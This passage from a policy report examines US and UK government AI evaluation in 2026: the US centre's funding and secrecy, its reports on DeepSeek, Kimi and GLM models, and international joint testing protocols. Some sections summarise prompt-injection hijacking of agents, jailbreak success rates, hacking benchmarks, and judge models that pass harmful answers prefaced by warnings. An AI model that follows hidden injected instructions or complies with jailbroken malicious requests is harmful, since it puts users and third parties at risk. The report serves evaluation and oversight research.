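The order also assigns some of the measuring to other bodies. The NSA's benchmark covers hacking, one of the centre's main subjects, and NIST has only a consulting role. Transformer reported in July that the centre would have a "crucial" part in the voluntary standards, but the framework is unpublished, so outsiders can't tell whether it was given that part.

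The quality of the centre's work is also hard to judge. Transformer notes that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by AISI and none found by the American centre. This is only weak evidence that the centre found less, since companies choose what to include and results from classified tests may not appear. But a tester that doesn't publish can't easily show its usefulness, which must make it harder to win arguments over funding or influence.

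The Associated Press reports that some people see the closer link to the White House as an opportunity for the centre to gain prominence and perhaps more funding. The events of June partly support this view, because influence then depended on access to the president's circle, and the centre had little such access. In Britain, AISI's chief technology officer also advises the prime minister, and AISI has a much larger budget than the US centre.

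AISI still publishes results that may embarrass developers or ministers. In Washington, White House involvement in 2026 led to the removal of a director, an announcement and a series of public reports. The centre's budget had not grown by November. An informal arrangement gives staff no protection if officials dislike a finding. Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or suppress results to please the AI industry, though the agency reported no case of this.

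Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, objected that treating model safety as a national security matter sidelines consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. The order supports his objection in one respect, since its benchmark measures only hacking. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a non-profit that works on technology and civil rights, asked what purpose government testing serves if the largest companies also hire their own evaluators. Those companies had promised Trump in the autumn that they would work with independent auditors. One answer is that a government tester, unlike private evaluators, can use classified information and has no fee to lose, but those advantages matter little if officials ignore its findings.

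### What secrecy protects

It makes sense to keep a hacking benchmark secret because its tasks may include working attacks on software that people still use, and a leak would make the scores less meaningful. Criminals and foreign governments could also use detailed results to identify the models most worth stealing. But the Congressional Research Service warns that concentrating sensitive model details and threat data in federal systems could attract attackers.

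None of these reasons requires the government to hide how reliable the test is. A benchmark with 100 tasks leaves a wide range of scores inconclusive, and people outside the scheme don't know whether the NSA uses 50 tasks or 5,000. They also don't know how many attempts a model gets, how hard the testers try to draw out its abilities, or what happens to a model that scores close to the threshold. The NSA could publish all of this without revealing any tasks, much as NIST publishes the methods and error rates of its face recognition tests.

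The White House has been more secretive than classification requires. When asked about the framework, an official told Axios that an unclassified document would not necessarily be made public. The government may want to keep sensitive negotiations with companies private, but that is a weaker reason for secrecy than protecting the test, and it does not justify concealing the general standard companies have to meet.

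The Federation of American Scientists proposes outside assessors, who could check the benchmark while keeping its tasks secret. The proposal copies FedRAMP, the procedure for approving cloud services for government use. Candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which already have secure buildings, technical staff and defence department contracts. These research centres would be independent of AI developers but less independent of the government, because the defence department, which pays them, includes the NSA. They could probably catch technical mistakes but might be slower to challenge a politically motivated decision.

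The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. Early access to a powerful model is valuable to a company that defends computer networks, and the order sets no test for who should get it. Publishing the criteria seems unlikely to help an attacker.

### Proposals for a legal basis and more money

The executive branch created the centre, and Congress has never passed a law establishing it, so a president could abolish it or give its work to another agency. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, argued in January that it was unhealthy for each administration to create a new agency for the same work (MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, agreed that the centre should have a basis in law, but wanted it to concentrate on standards. FedScoop reported that by July Kratsios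 was emphasising model testing, and that he told Congress the centre needed money to recruit experts who could earn far more in industry.

Obernolte introduced the AI Security and Innovation Act with co-sponsors from both parties on 18 June. The bill would write the centre into law and authorise $20 million a year, twice its present budget. It also calls for a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST and give it further powers. During the House Science Committee's debate, Obernolte offered an amendment to raise the sum to $100 million and then withdrew it. According to Transformer, House rules prevented the committee from exceeding $20 million. The committee did add a duty to assess trends in AI systems that do AI research on their own.

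The committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June. The American Institute of Physics' tracker page, *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026*, lists no action since then.

The Great American AI Act is much broader. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft of nearly 270 pages two days after Trump signed the executive order. The draft would authorise $100 million a year for the centre from fiscal 2027 to 2029 (FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*). It would let the centre pay technical experts more than normal government salaries, Cybersecurity Dive reports. It would also move the centre out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, and have the centre license private auditors.

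Most of the opposition was to a different part of the draft, which would stop states from regulating the development of frontier models. Democrats objected to this, while some Republicans thought the regulation in the draft would harm innovation. As of July nobody had formally introduced the bill, and Transformer wrote that it had almost no chance of passing in this Congress. Its sponsors were trying to pass parts of it separately.

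Either bill would make the centre harder to abolish and probably easier to staff. But neither the money nor the legal status would have given it a say in the Fable decision, because officials could still have ignored its results. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI expected the smaller bill to let the centre do roughly what it does now, slightly better and on a slightly larger scale.

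Congress returned from the November elections with a crowded agenda and little time, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Any bill not passed before the new Congress begins in January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters would have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both chambers of the new Congress. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, has said she would have supported the $100 million amendment.

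## American and British tests of Chinese open-weight models

Outsiders know little about most of the US centre's tests of American models, but Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* counts five published reports on Chinese models by August 2026. AISI published a study of some of the same Chinese models in July 2026. The two institutes' measurements largely agree where they overlap, but their conclusions read very differently because the institutes asked different questions and chose different models for comparison.

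### The DeepSeek report

The centre published its first report on Chinese models on 30 September 2025, as the Trump administration's AI Action Plan had instructed. It tested three models from DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) against four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* lists 19 benchmarks, some public and some that the centre had built with universities and other agencies.

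NIST's main performance finding was that the best American model beat V3.1, the best DeepSeek model, on almost every benchmark. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick concluded that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". CAISI's scores, which it reprinted that December in a report on another Chinese model, support a more mixed conclusion. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

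| Benchmark | GPT-5 (closed) | gpt-oss (open-weight) | DeepSeek V3.1 (open-weight) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (hacking) | 65.6 | 42.2 | 36.7 |
| Cybench (hacking) | 73.5 | 49.5 | 40.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 63.0 | 42.6 | 54.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 89.8 | 85.5 | 89.0 |
| MMMLU (knowledge, many languages) | 87.7 | 77.7 | 82.2 |
| GPQA (science) | 86.9 | 71.2 | 79.3 |
| SMT 2025 (maths) | 91.8 | 82.3 | 86.2 |
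| OTIS-AIME 2025 (maths) | 91.9 | 72.9 | 77.6 |

GPT-5 led on all eight benchmarks, by a wide margin in hacking and by less than a point on MMLU-Pro. But DeepSeek's V3.1 beat gpt-oss, the American model that users could also download, on six of the eight. A company that wanted to run a model on its own computers might reasonably have chosen V3.1.

NIST also announced that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones. Its evidence was that one American model, which Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies as GPT-5 mini, cost 35% less on average for similar performance. DeepSeek's list prices were lower, but the centre sensibly counted the whole cost of finishing a task. However, one cheaper model is not enough to show that American models in general were cheaper.

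The security results were much worse for DeepSeek. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as an email. Agents based on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, followed such instructions 12 times as often as the American frontier models. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

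NIST reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as American models did. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) gives the rates for V3.1 on one set of questions: 5% of answers in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2 to 3% for the American models. A rate of 12% instead of 3% is a fourfold difference, but the percentages also show that most answers were free of these narratives. The centre had to design this test itself because no standard one existed, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek*.

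### Later reports

The December 2025 report covered Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot. The centre called it the most capable Chinese model at its release but only a modest improvement on V3.1. Its answers agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, roughly the same as R1-0528, but only 7% in English. These results fit poorly with Just Security's statement that the centre has found such alignment increasing with every new Chinese model, in English as well as Mandarin.

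CAISI (2026) reported in May that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. This time DeepSeek was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks.

In June the White House stopped the centre from publishing assessments. On 30 June Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked officials to let it resume and mentioned its work on Chinese models (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Two more reports on Chinese models appeared in July, so officials seem to have made an exception for them.

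CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) has a more cautious tone than the DeepSeek report and includes results favourable to a Chinese company. None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2, although attacks that the centre tailored to it succeeded sooner than they did against closed American models. It refused most openly malicious hacking requests but never refused to help develop an attack when the request did not sound malicious. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

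The centre did not test GLM-5.2's political content. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, complained to Lutnick in August that the centre had stopped publishing such findings, although the AI Action Plan had asked for them. Readers therefore can't tell from the 2025 and 2026 reports whether Chinese models have become less political or the centre has only stopped reporting on the subject.

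### How a gap in months is calculated

AISI uses the simpler method of testing an open-weight model, finding the closed models with similar scores, and counting the months between their release dates. GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026 and did about as well on a set of hacking tasks as Opus 4.6, from February, so the gap is four months.

The US centre first combines many benchmarks into one score, using a method from school testing called item response theory. It assumes that a model's chance of solving a task depends only on the model's ability and the task's difficulty:

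chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A computer then finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results. The centre converts ability to a scale on which every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260. On a task that V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving, Opus 4.6 would have about a 76% chance and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

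The centre converts points into months by finding when American models were at V4 Pro's level. GPT-5, which was about eight months old, performed similarly. American models had gained roughly 460 points since its release, or nearly 60 a month. V4 Pro's score has a margin of error of 28 points either way, equivalent to only about half a month at that pace.

The choice of tests matters far more. The table gives the gaps that different testers found for the same two models.

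| Open-weight model | Tester and tests | Similar closed model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek, benchmarks of its own choice | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, separate hacking tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, simulated network | Below Sonnet 4.5 | Over 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | US centre, five fields | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
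| GLM-5.2 | US centre, hacking | Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, separate hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | US centre, all fields | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, simulated network | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

The difference between two months and eight comes largely from a few benchmarks. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three of the centre's maths tests. It fell well behind on a set of hacking puzzles (32% to 46%), on abstract reasoning (46% to 63%) and on PortBench, a secret programming test (44% to 60%). DeepSeek had left these three out of its report. The company may have picked benchmarks that suited its model, or the model's training data may have included some public questions. The centre says it committed to its list of benchmarks before it had any results, which makes its figure more credible than DeepSeek's. However, in its chart contrasting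 the two sets of results, the centre included only those of its own benchmarks on which V4 Pro lagged.

### The British study

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 separate tasks, which ranged from those a data analyst could manage to those for specialists with ten years' experience. It also ran each model ten times on The Last Ones, the simulated company network from its earlier tests.

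The lower figure in the range of 4 to 7 months comes from the separate tasks and the upper one from the network, so the range is not a margin of error. AISI's summary applies it to both GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro, but on the network V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the frontier of hacking ability. The range therefore fits GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model of the time, better than it fits the two together. The apparent narrowing is based on two new models and on older tests that AISI had not published, so it is suggestive but far from certain.

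Other measures show different trends. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* pointed out that the US centre's May chart of overall ability showed the gap between American and Chinese models widening, while an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis showed it roughly constant. All three could be right, since they cover different abilities and periods.

The gap in months can also be measured only for levels of ability that open-weight models have already reached. GLM-5.2 matched the closed models of February 2026 four months later. In April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and AISI warned that its figure for the gap did not predict how soon open-weight models would repeat them.

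*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Moonshot's new model, Kimi K3, completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. But when tested on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target. The leading American models did so for an average of 20 flaws.

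CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues for judging Chinese models by what they can do as well as by how far behind they are. That seems right for security, because a poorly defended network may be vulnerable even to a model that lags behind the best. AISI emphasises that the lag also matters because it gives defenders time to prepare before abilities now found in closed models become available to anyone, without the same safeguards.

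### Different questions, different conclusions

Both institutes found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 at hacking about four months after Opus 4.6 came out. The US centre was comparing countries, so it wrote that the Chinese model was still significantly less capable than the strongest American ones. AISI was asking how much time defenders had. It concluded that this time was short and had shrunk since 2025, but was uncertain whether the gap would change in future. Its study lists both the benefits and the risks of open weights, and never mentions that the open-weight models it tested were Chinese.

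Cost results depend just as heavily on the comparison model. The US centre looked for an American model that was about as good as V4 Pro and not much more expensive per token. Only GPT-5.4 mini qualified, and V4 Pro ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive than it, depending on the benchmark. AISI compared V4 Pro with Opus 4.5, its nearest match in hacking ability, and found that V4 Pro cost $0.28 per solved task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much. The tasks and prices differed too, but most of the contrast probably comes from the choice of comparison model. The American comparison is the relevant one for a buyer looking for the cheapest adequate model, and the British one for estimating how much cheaper attacks will become.

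AISI also has some stake in the results. It relies on American developers of closed models for early access, and until 2026 it had published assessments only of American systems, according to Just Security.

### The charge of protectionism

The harshest criticism of the DeepSeek report came from Eric Hartford, who develops Dolphin, a family of AI models without the usual restrictions. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford called the report a policy document meant to protect American commercial and strategic interests by discouraging the use of Chinese models. Hartford acknowledges that he has a stake in the popularity of open-weight models.

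Some of the objections are mistaken. The four American models in the comparison included an open one, gpt-oss, contrary to Hartford's claim that the centre had not compared DeepSeek with other open models. Hartford also argued that a downloaded model is safe because it sends no data to China, which is true of a model that only answers questions but not of an agent. The centre ran the downloaded models on its own servers, and the hijacked agents still sent phishing emails and gave away passwords in a simulated office. A company could suffer the same attack even if no data went to China. NIST's summary doesn't report any spyware or hidden back door.

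Other objections are harder to answer. The centre left out older American models, which might have shown that weak safeguards are typical of a developer's early products. It tested for Chinese political bias but not for American bias. Outsiders also can't check its private benchmarks, as with any held-out test.

The figures have held up fairly well. Anyone can download the models and repeat the public benchmarks. AISI used different tasks and found GLM-5.2 comparable to the same American model as the centre did. For V4 Pro, the centre reproduced one of DeepSeek's own results to check that it had set the model up properly. The centre also reported that V4 Pro was cheaper and that GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking, which an institute that simply wanted to help American companies would have been unlikely to do.

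The charge applies more strongly to what officials did with the measurements. Lutnick used the DeepSeek results to call reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted", which a benchmark cannot establish. Officials also control when results are published. According to the Just Security article, whose author led AI diplomacy at the State Department and saw this happen, the centre tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but the results went unpublished for months because the Commerce Department's leaders could not decide what to do.

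### Testing without the developer

The centre did not need permission from Z.ai, which made GLM-5.2, to test the model. The centre downloaded it from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and ran it on its own cloud servers. Z.ai therefore could not record the secret questions, limit the number of attempts or end the test.

The institutes have this freedom only once the weights are public. They tested Kimi K3 four days before Moonshot was due to release its weights, and the way the model was hosted limited them to a few tests. The American estimate of the model's overall hacking ability is based on a single benchmark and has a wide margin of error.

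Results for a downloaded model may not apply to the developer's own app, which can have extra filters. They are also a poor guide to what a determined criminal would face, since anyone with the weights can train the model to stop refusing. The centre acknowledges both points in its GLM-5.2 report.

When the centre compared GLM-5.2's abilities with those of American models, it used versions of the American models that the public cannot get, with their outer layer of safeguards off. An attacker choosing between GLM-5.2 and the public version of a better American model may therefore find GLM-5.2 more useful than its ranking suggests. For the safeguard tests, the centre switched the American filters on and added none to the Chinese models. That reflects how people would use each model, but it doesn't isolate how well each company trained its model to refuse.

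Chinese developers also lack the working relationship that lets OpenAI or Anthropic discuss a weakness with the testers and fix it before release. The centre partly made up for this by using Z.ai's recommended settings, including a special prompt without which GLM-5.2's maths scores were 5 to 10% lower, and by printing the company's claims beside its own findings. But it took those claims from Z.ai's launch announcement, and the report includes no reply from the company to the results.

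### Fair rules for judging foreign competitors

The centre already chooses its benchmarks before it sees the results, which is good practice. It could also choose the comparison models and main charts in advance, since these are the choices that national interest can most easily bias. Each report on an open-weight model should include the best domestic open-weight model as well as the best closed one, and should give actual rates next to any ratio such as "12 times more likely".

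The testing institute should send the developer a draft a few days before publication and print its reply, but the developer should not be able to block any of the report. That delay would conflict with CNAS's proposal that the Commerce Department publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each advanced Chinese model's release. The Kimi K3 report took a week and covered only two kinds of test. Publishing a short preliminary result quickly, then a full report with the developer's reply, would probably satisfy both aims.

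The most important rule is to publish results for domestic models on the same terms as for foreign ones, which the US government was not doing in 2026. The text of the Kimi K3 report names the Chinese models but gives only an average score for the leading American models, without naming them. Readers abroad have reason to distrust an institute that may publish the weaknesses of foreign products but not of domestic ones.

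The fairness of these tests will matter more if they start to determine which models can be sold. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) proposes testing every model for the same dangers, wherever it was made, and allowing only those that pass into the American market. The earlier Just Security article also calls for a common standard for American and foreign models. Although no one has written that standard yet, the article predicts that no Chinese model would come close to meeting it.

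## Joint tests by institutes in several countries

A common standard for American and foreign models would work only if institutes in different countries could run the same test and get the same result. When three institutes first tried this, in late 2024, their scores for the same model differed by up to 6.5 percentage points.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its *Mission Statement* (2024) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Britain has coordinated the network since December 2025, when it was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The network runs joint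 tests and publishes guidance but does not make rules.

### How two settings moved a score by six points

The American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on the school maths problems in GSM8K. All three gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason before answering. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives the first results as 96.4% for the American institute, 94.8% for the British and 89.9% for the Singaporean.

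The institutes exchanged code and transcripts and traced the differences to two settings. One was the limit on the length of the model's output. A model that reaches the limit while still reasoning gets no credit because it never gives a final answer. The other was the parser, the program that extracts the final answer from the output, which can miss a correct answer in an unexpected format. After the teams aligned these settings, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

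The correction cut the model's apparent failure rate in Singapore from 10.1% to 3.8%, though the model itself had not changed. That difference was more than ten times the standard errors that the other two institutes reported, so a margin of error would not have revealed the problem. If a rule had applied to models scoring above 95%, it would have covered Llama in the United States, but in Singapore only after the correction. In Britain, Llama's score would have been just too low.

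The institutes deliberately used different prompts on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions. With the British institute's basic instructions, the model scored 73.3 out of 100. The American institute asked the model to reason and spent extra time improving its instructions, and the model scored 82.7. Both results are valid, but the American institute did more to draw out the model's abilities.

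### Grading answers in ten languages

In the next exercise, which the network reported in February 2025, members tested whether safeguards worked outside English. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes more than 6,000 newly translated prompts on subjects such as crime, privacy and copyright. Singapore's institute gave them to two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. Human graders found an average of 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Results in other languages were usually slightly worse than in English.

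A third AI model also graded the answers. Such "judge models" are much cheaper than people, but this one's grades differed from the human grades on 18.9% of the Japanese answers, 15.0% of the Telugu and 10.6% of the Mandarin. Its most common mistake was to accept an answer that began with a warning and then gave harmful information. For example, when a user asked about running a DNA test on a named man's hair, it accepted a reply that mentioned legal concerns but also explained what the test would need.

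An exactly translated prompt did not always test what it was meant to test. Canadian staff graded the Cantonese answers and found that one prompt, meant to test copyright infringement, involved T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The poem's copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so the request was legal there.

The same exercise included hacking tests, for which the members agreed on all their prompts in advance. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) says this saved time that was spent reconciling results in the pilot.

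### Agents, fraud and private information

The largest exercise tested AI agents, and every member of the network except the United States took part. The network published the results at a meeting in Vancouver in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results.

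Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. It gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu. One agent used Model A, a large closed model, and the other used Model B, a smaller open-weight one. The agents could use simulated tools, which looked like email or banking software but had no real-world effects. Staff from the participating institutes then graded the transcripts in languages they knew.

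The correct behaviour depended on the type of task:

- In 93 tasks the user asked for something harmful, and the agent passed only by refusing.
- In 38 tasks the request was harmless, but the agent faced a hijacking attempt through a hidden instruction. It passed if the attempt failed, but not if it refused the user's request.
- In 25 tasks the request was harmless but vague or risky, such as posting a list of tweets, one of which contained a password. The agent passed by leaving out the password or asking the user what to do.

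Model A passed 46% of the tasks and Model B 23%, averaged over the languages. Model A's results ranged from about 33% to 57%. With only 156 tasks, the margin of error is about eight points either way, so many of the differences between languages could be due to chance. The gap of about 25 points between Model A's English and Telugu results is less likely to be. Both agents refused in English to pose as a phone company and send a customer a fake link, but did so in Telugu.

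A higher pass rate did not always mean a safer agent. Canada's graders found that agents working in Farsi often left harmful tasks half finished because they could not use the translated tools, and expected these agents to become less safe in Farsi as they became more capable. The French institute concluded that a single pass rate combining all three types of task was extremely difficult to interpret.

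Some institutes also varied the test. South Korea's institute ran Model A at eleven settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, and found no significant effect on safety. France's institute tried a different agent and rewrote the judge's instructions, which had asked the judge to work out which type of task it was grading, although the testers already knew.

### How well models judged the agents

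The UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* reports that two judge models, grading the same transcripts as the humans, disagreed with them about 23% and 28% of the time on average. The table, from the Japanese institute's breakdown for one judge, shows how this disagreement can affect pass rates on the English tasks.

| Type of task | Model A: humans | Model A: judge | Model B: humans | Model B: judge |
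|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request (93) | 49% | 66% | 33% | 53% |
| Hidden malicious instruction (38) | 66% | 26% | 8% | 13% |
| Harmless but risky request (25) | 68% | 68% | 28% | 72% |

These percentages mean that the humans and the judge each gave Model A 88 passes. The totals match only because the judge was too lenient on harmful requests and too strict on hidden instructions. The humans gave Model B 41 passes, while the judge gave it 72. A regulator relying on the judge would have thought the two agents were much closer in safety than the humans did.

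Human grades are an imperfect standard too. The weaker agent's pass rate on the 25 harmless but risky tasks in English is 12% in Australia's chapter and 28% in Japan's. Seah and colleagues don't explain the gap, but both institutes had checked the English grades, and their staff may have judged borderline cases differently. For instance, an agent that sent a doctor personal data without removing the patient's name passed only if this was considered acceptable.

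The Canadian team suggested screening requests with a separate safety filter, which flagged 96.5% of the Telugu tasks on sensitive information as harmful. But most of those tasks began with a harmless request, so the filter might also block a lot of legitimate work.

### The cyber tests

The UK institute led the hacking tests, working with the EU's AI Office and Australia. They tested two openly released models, which Seah and colleagues call E and F, on capture-the-flag puzzles from two public collections, Cybench (40 hard puzzles) and Intercode (79 mostly easier ones).

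The institutes agreed on a baseline of ten attempts per puzzle, a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt and a temperature of 0.7. Then they changed one setting at a time.

| Setting | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzle collection | Cybench or Intercode | Model E solved about 10% or 68%; Model F about 8% or 57% |
| Temperature | 0.55 to 1.15 | Model E did worse at high temperatures; Model F changed little |
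| Token limit | 2.5 million to 5 million | Almost no additional successes |
| Prompt | Two alternatives | No significant effect |
| Tools | Removal of the Python or command-line tool | No significant effect on success, but far more tokens used |

The choice of puzzles mattered far more than anything else. The other findings depend heavily on the details. For example, Model F had additional settings that ruled out unlikely words, which may be why a high temperature affected it less. Removing a tool made little difference, partly because the models could do the same work in other ways, such as running command-line instructions from within Python.

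The token result is also a poor guide to newer models. Models E and F gained little beyond one million tokens, but Claude Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million in AISI's tests of April 2026. An institute that had kept the 2025 token limit would have badly underestimated the newer model's capabilities.

Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode puzzles on some attempts and failed them on others. Its score would therefore be much higher if testers counted a puzzle as solved after one success in ten attempts than if they averaged the attempts.

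### What a shared protocol has to fix

If two institutes agree only to "run Cybench", they leave most details of the test undecided. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science defines a protocol as the full set of procedures in an evaluation. Its guidance and the joint exercises suggest that testers should settle the following points in order.

1. The version of the tasks. One Intercode puzzle told the model to open "encrypt.txt" when the file's name was "encrypt.py", and four of ten attempts failed as a result. If only one institute corrects the mistake, the two are running different tests. Each version therefore needs a number.
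2. The version of the model and the company hosting it. Hosts may compress a model to save money, and this can reduce its abilities.
3. The prompt, including its language and any worked examples.
4. The tools and internet access. Both models failed another Intercode puzzle on all ten attempts. In at least one of them, the test system could not download a file the puzzle needed.
5. The number of attempts, and whether the score is the average or the best of them.
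6. The budget for each attempt in tokens, time or money. A short trial with a similar model can show where additional tokens stop helping.
7. The scoring. Testers have to specify the parser or the judge model, define a pass, and decide what to do with tasks that nobody can assess. They should also compare a sample of the judge's grades with human ones.
8. The report. It should give the settings, the margin of error and any excluded tasks, and the institute should keep complete transcripts so that others can look for mistakes.

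The network recommends always scoring every model the same way, but allows different prompts when the aim is to find each model's best performance. In that case, a protocol could keep the effort equal instead, for example by giving testers the same number of hours to improve each model's prompt.

### Inspect

Shared software can handle some of these points. The UK AI Security Institute released its testing software, Inspect, as open source in April 2024, and added a library of dozens of ready-made tests that November. To build an evaluation, a tester combines a set of tasks, a procedure for attempting them and a scoring method. Inspect sends the prompts to the model, runs the model's tools, handles errors and records each step.

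This gives institutes a common format for tests and transcripts, even when the models come from different developers. An institute can rerun another's test without rewriting it, which removes one source of mistakes. Non-profits in several countries have also adopted AISI's tools (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*).

Institutes that use Inspect still have to decide which tasks are worth running, how much effort to put into the prompt, and what counts as harmful. Two institutes can use the same software with different token limits and get different scores. Singapore has its own open-source alternative, Moonshot, and the 2024 pilot used both Moonshot and Inspect.

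### What the members agree on

In February 2026 the network published eight points of consensus in the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Several, such as stating a test's purpose in advance and reporting uncertainty, match NIST's draft guidance. The network also agreed that evaluators should check their results, report each evaluation separately and describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them. Non-specialists should be able to understand the main findings, and tests should take account of different languages and cultures.

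These principles are sensible but too general to make two institutes' results comparable. They don't specify how many tasks a test needs or how much disagreement between graders is acceptable. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) calls the consensus "preliminary".

The members left five questions open:

- whether every test needs a theory of how the measured ability could lead to harm
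- what testers with limited resources should do first
- which methods and results they should keep secret
- how flexible report templates should be
- how to test a whole AI system, including the software around the model

Individual institutes have since proposed answers to some of these questions. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises three of these answers. France's institute recommends identifying which decision a test will inform and starting with a cheap version of the test. Canada's favours publishing as much as possible, except material such as weapons-related test data and methods of breaking safeguards. Singapore's describes how to build realistic tests of whole systems.

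The network completed its first detailed guidance in July 2026. The guidance does not cover tests of agents or safeguards, the kinds of test that produced AISI's most important findings that year. The members planned to work on agents next.

### One protocol or several

The main argument for a single protocol is that it would make results comparable. If Japan's institute finds a model more dangerous than Canada's does, officials need to know whether the difference comes from the model or the test. A single protocol could also spare developers from repeating similar tests in every country. Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, draws an analogy with aviation, where governments replaced differing national rules with a common framework in 1944 and accident rates later fell dramatically.

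But a mistake in a shared test affects everyone who uses it. The institutes found the problem with Singapore's maths score because three teams had set up the test separately. If all three had used the same faulty parser, they would have agreed on the wrong score. Errors can also go unnoticed in joint work. Seah and colleagues mix up Models E and F in their conclusions on temperature, contradicting their detailed results, and the UK AI Security Institute repeats the mistake in its summary.

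A developer can also train a model to do well on a known test, and would have a strong incentive to do so if ten governments used the same test. Keeping the tasks secret reduces this risk, but sharing them among ten institutes creates more opportunities for a leak.

Institutes should probably share rules for scoring, recording and reporting, but write many of their own tasks. They could also run a small common set of tasks independently and compare the results, as in the 2024 pilot, to find faults in their equipment. Agreement between results is more convincing when the tests differ. For example, the British and American institutes used different hacking tasks and both matched GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6, so a flaw in one set of tasks was unlikely to explain both results.

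Such an arrangement would cost more than a single test, and developers would still have to deal with several institutes. The extra cost seems worth paying for a rule that could keep a model off the market, but a single protocol would usually be enough for routine tests, such as those of translation quality.

### Whether regulators accept foreign results

As of early December 2026, no regulator is known to accept another country's test of an AI model in place of its own. Such an arrangement, usually called mutual recognition, has only been proposed. In October, Britain and Canada said they would work on compatible standards that could lead to recognition of each other's security practices. They were only "exploring" coordinated evaluations, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026).

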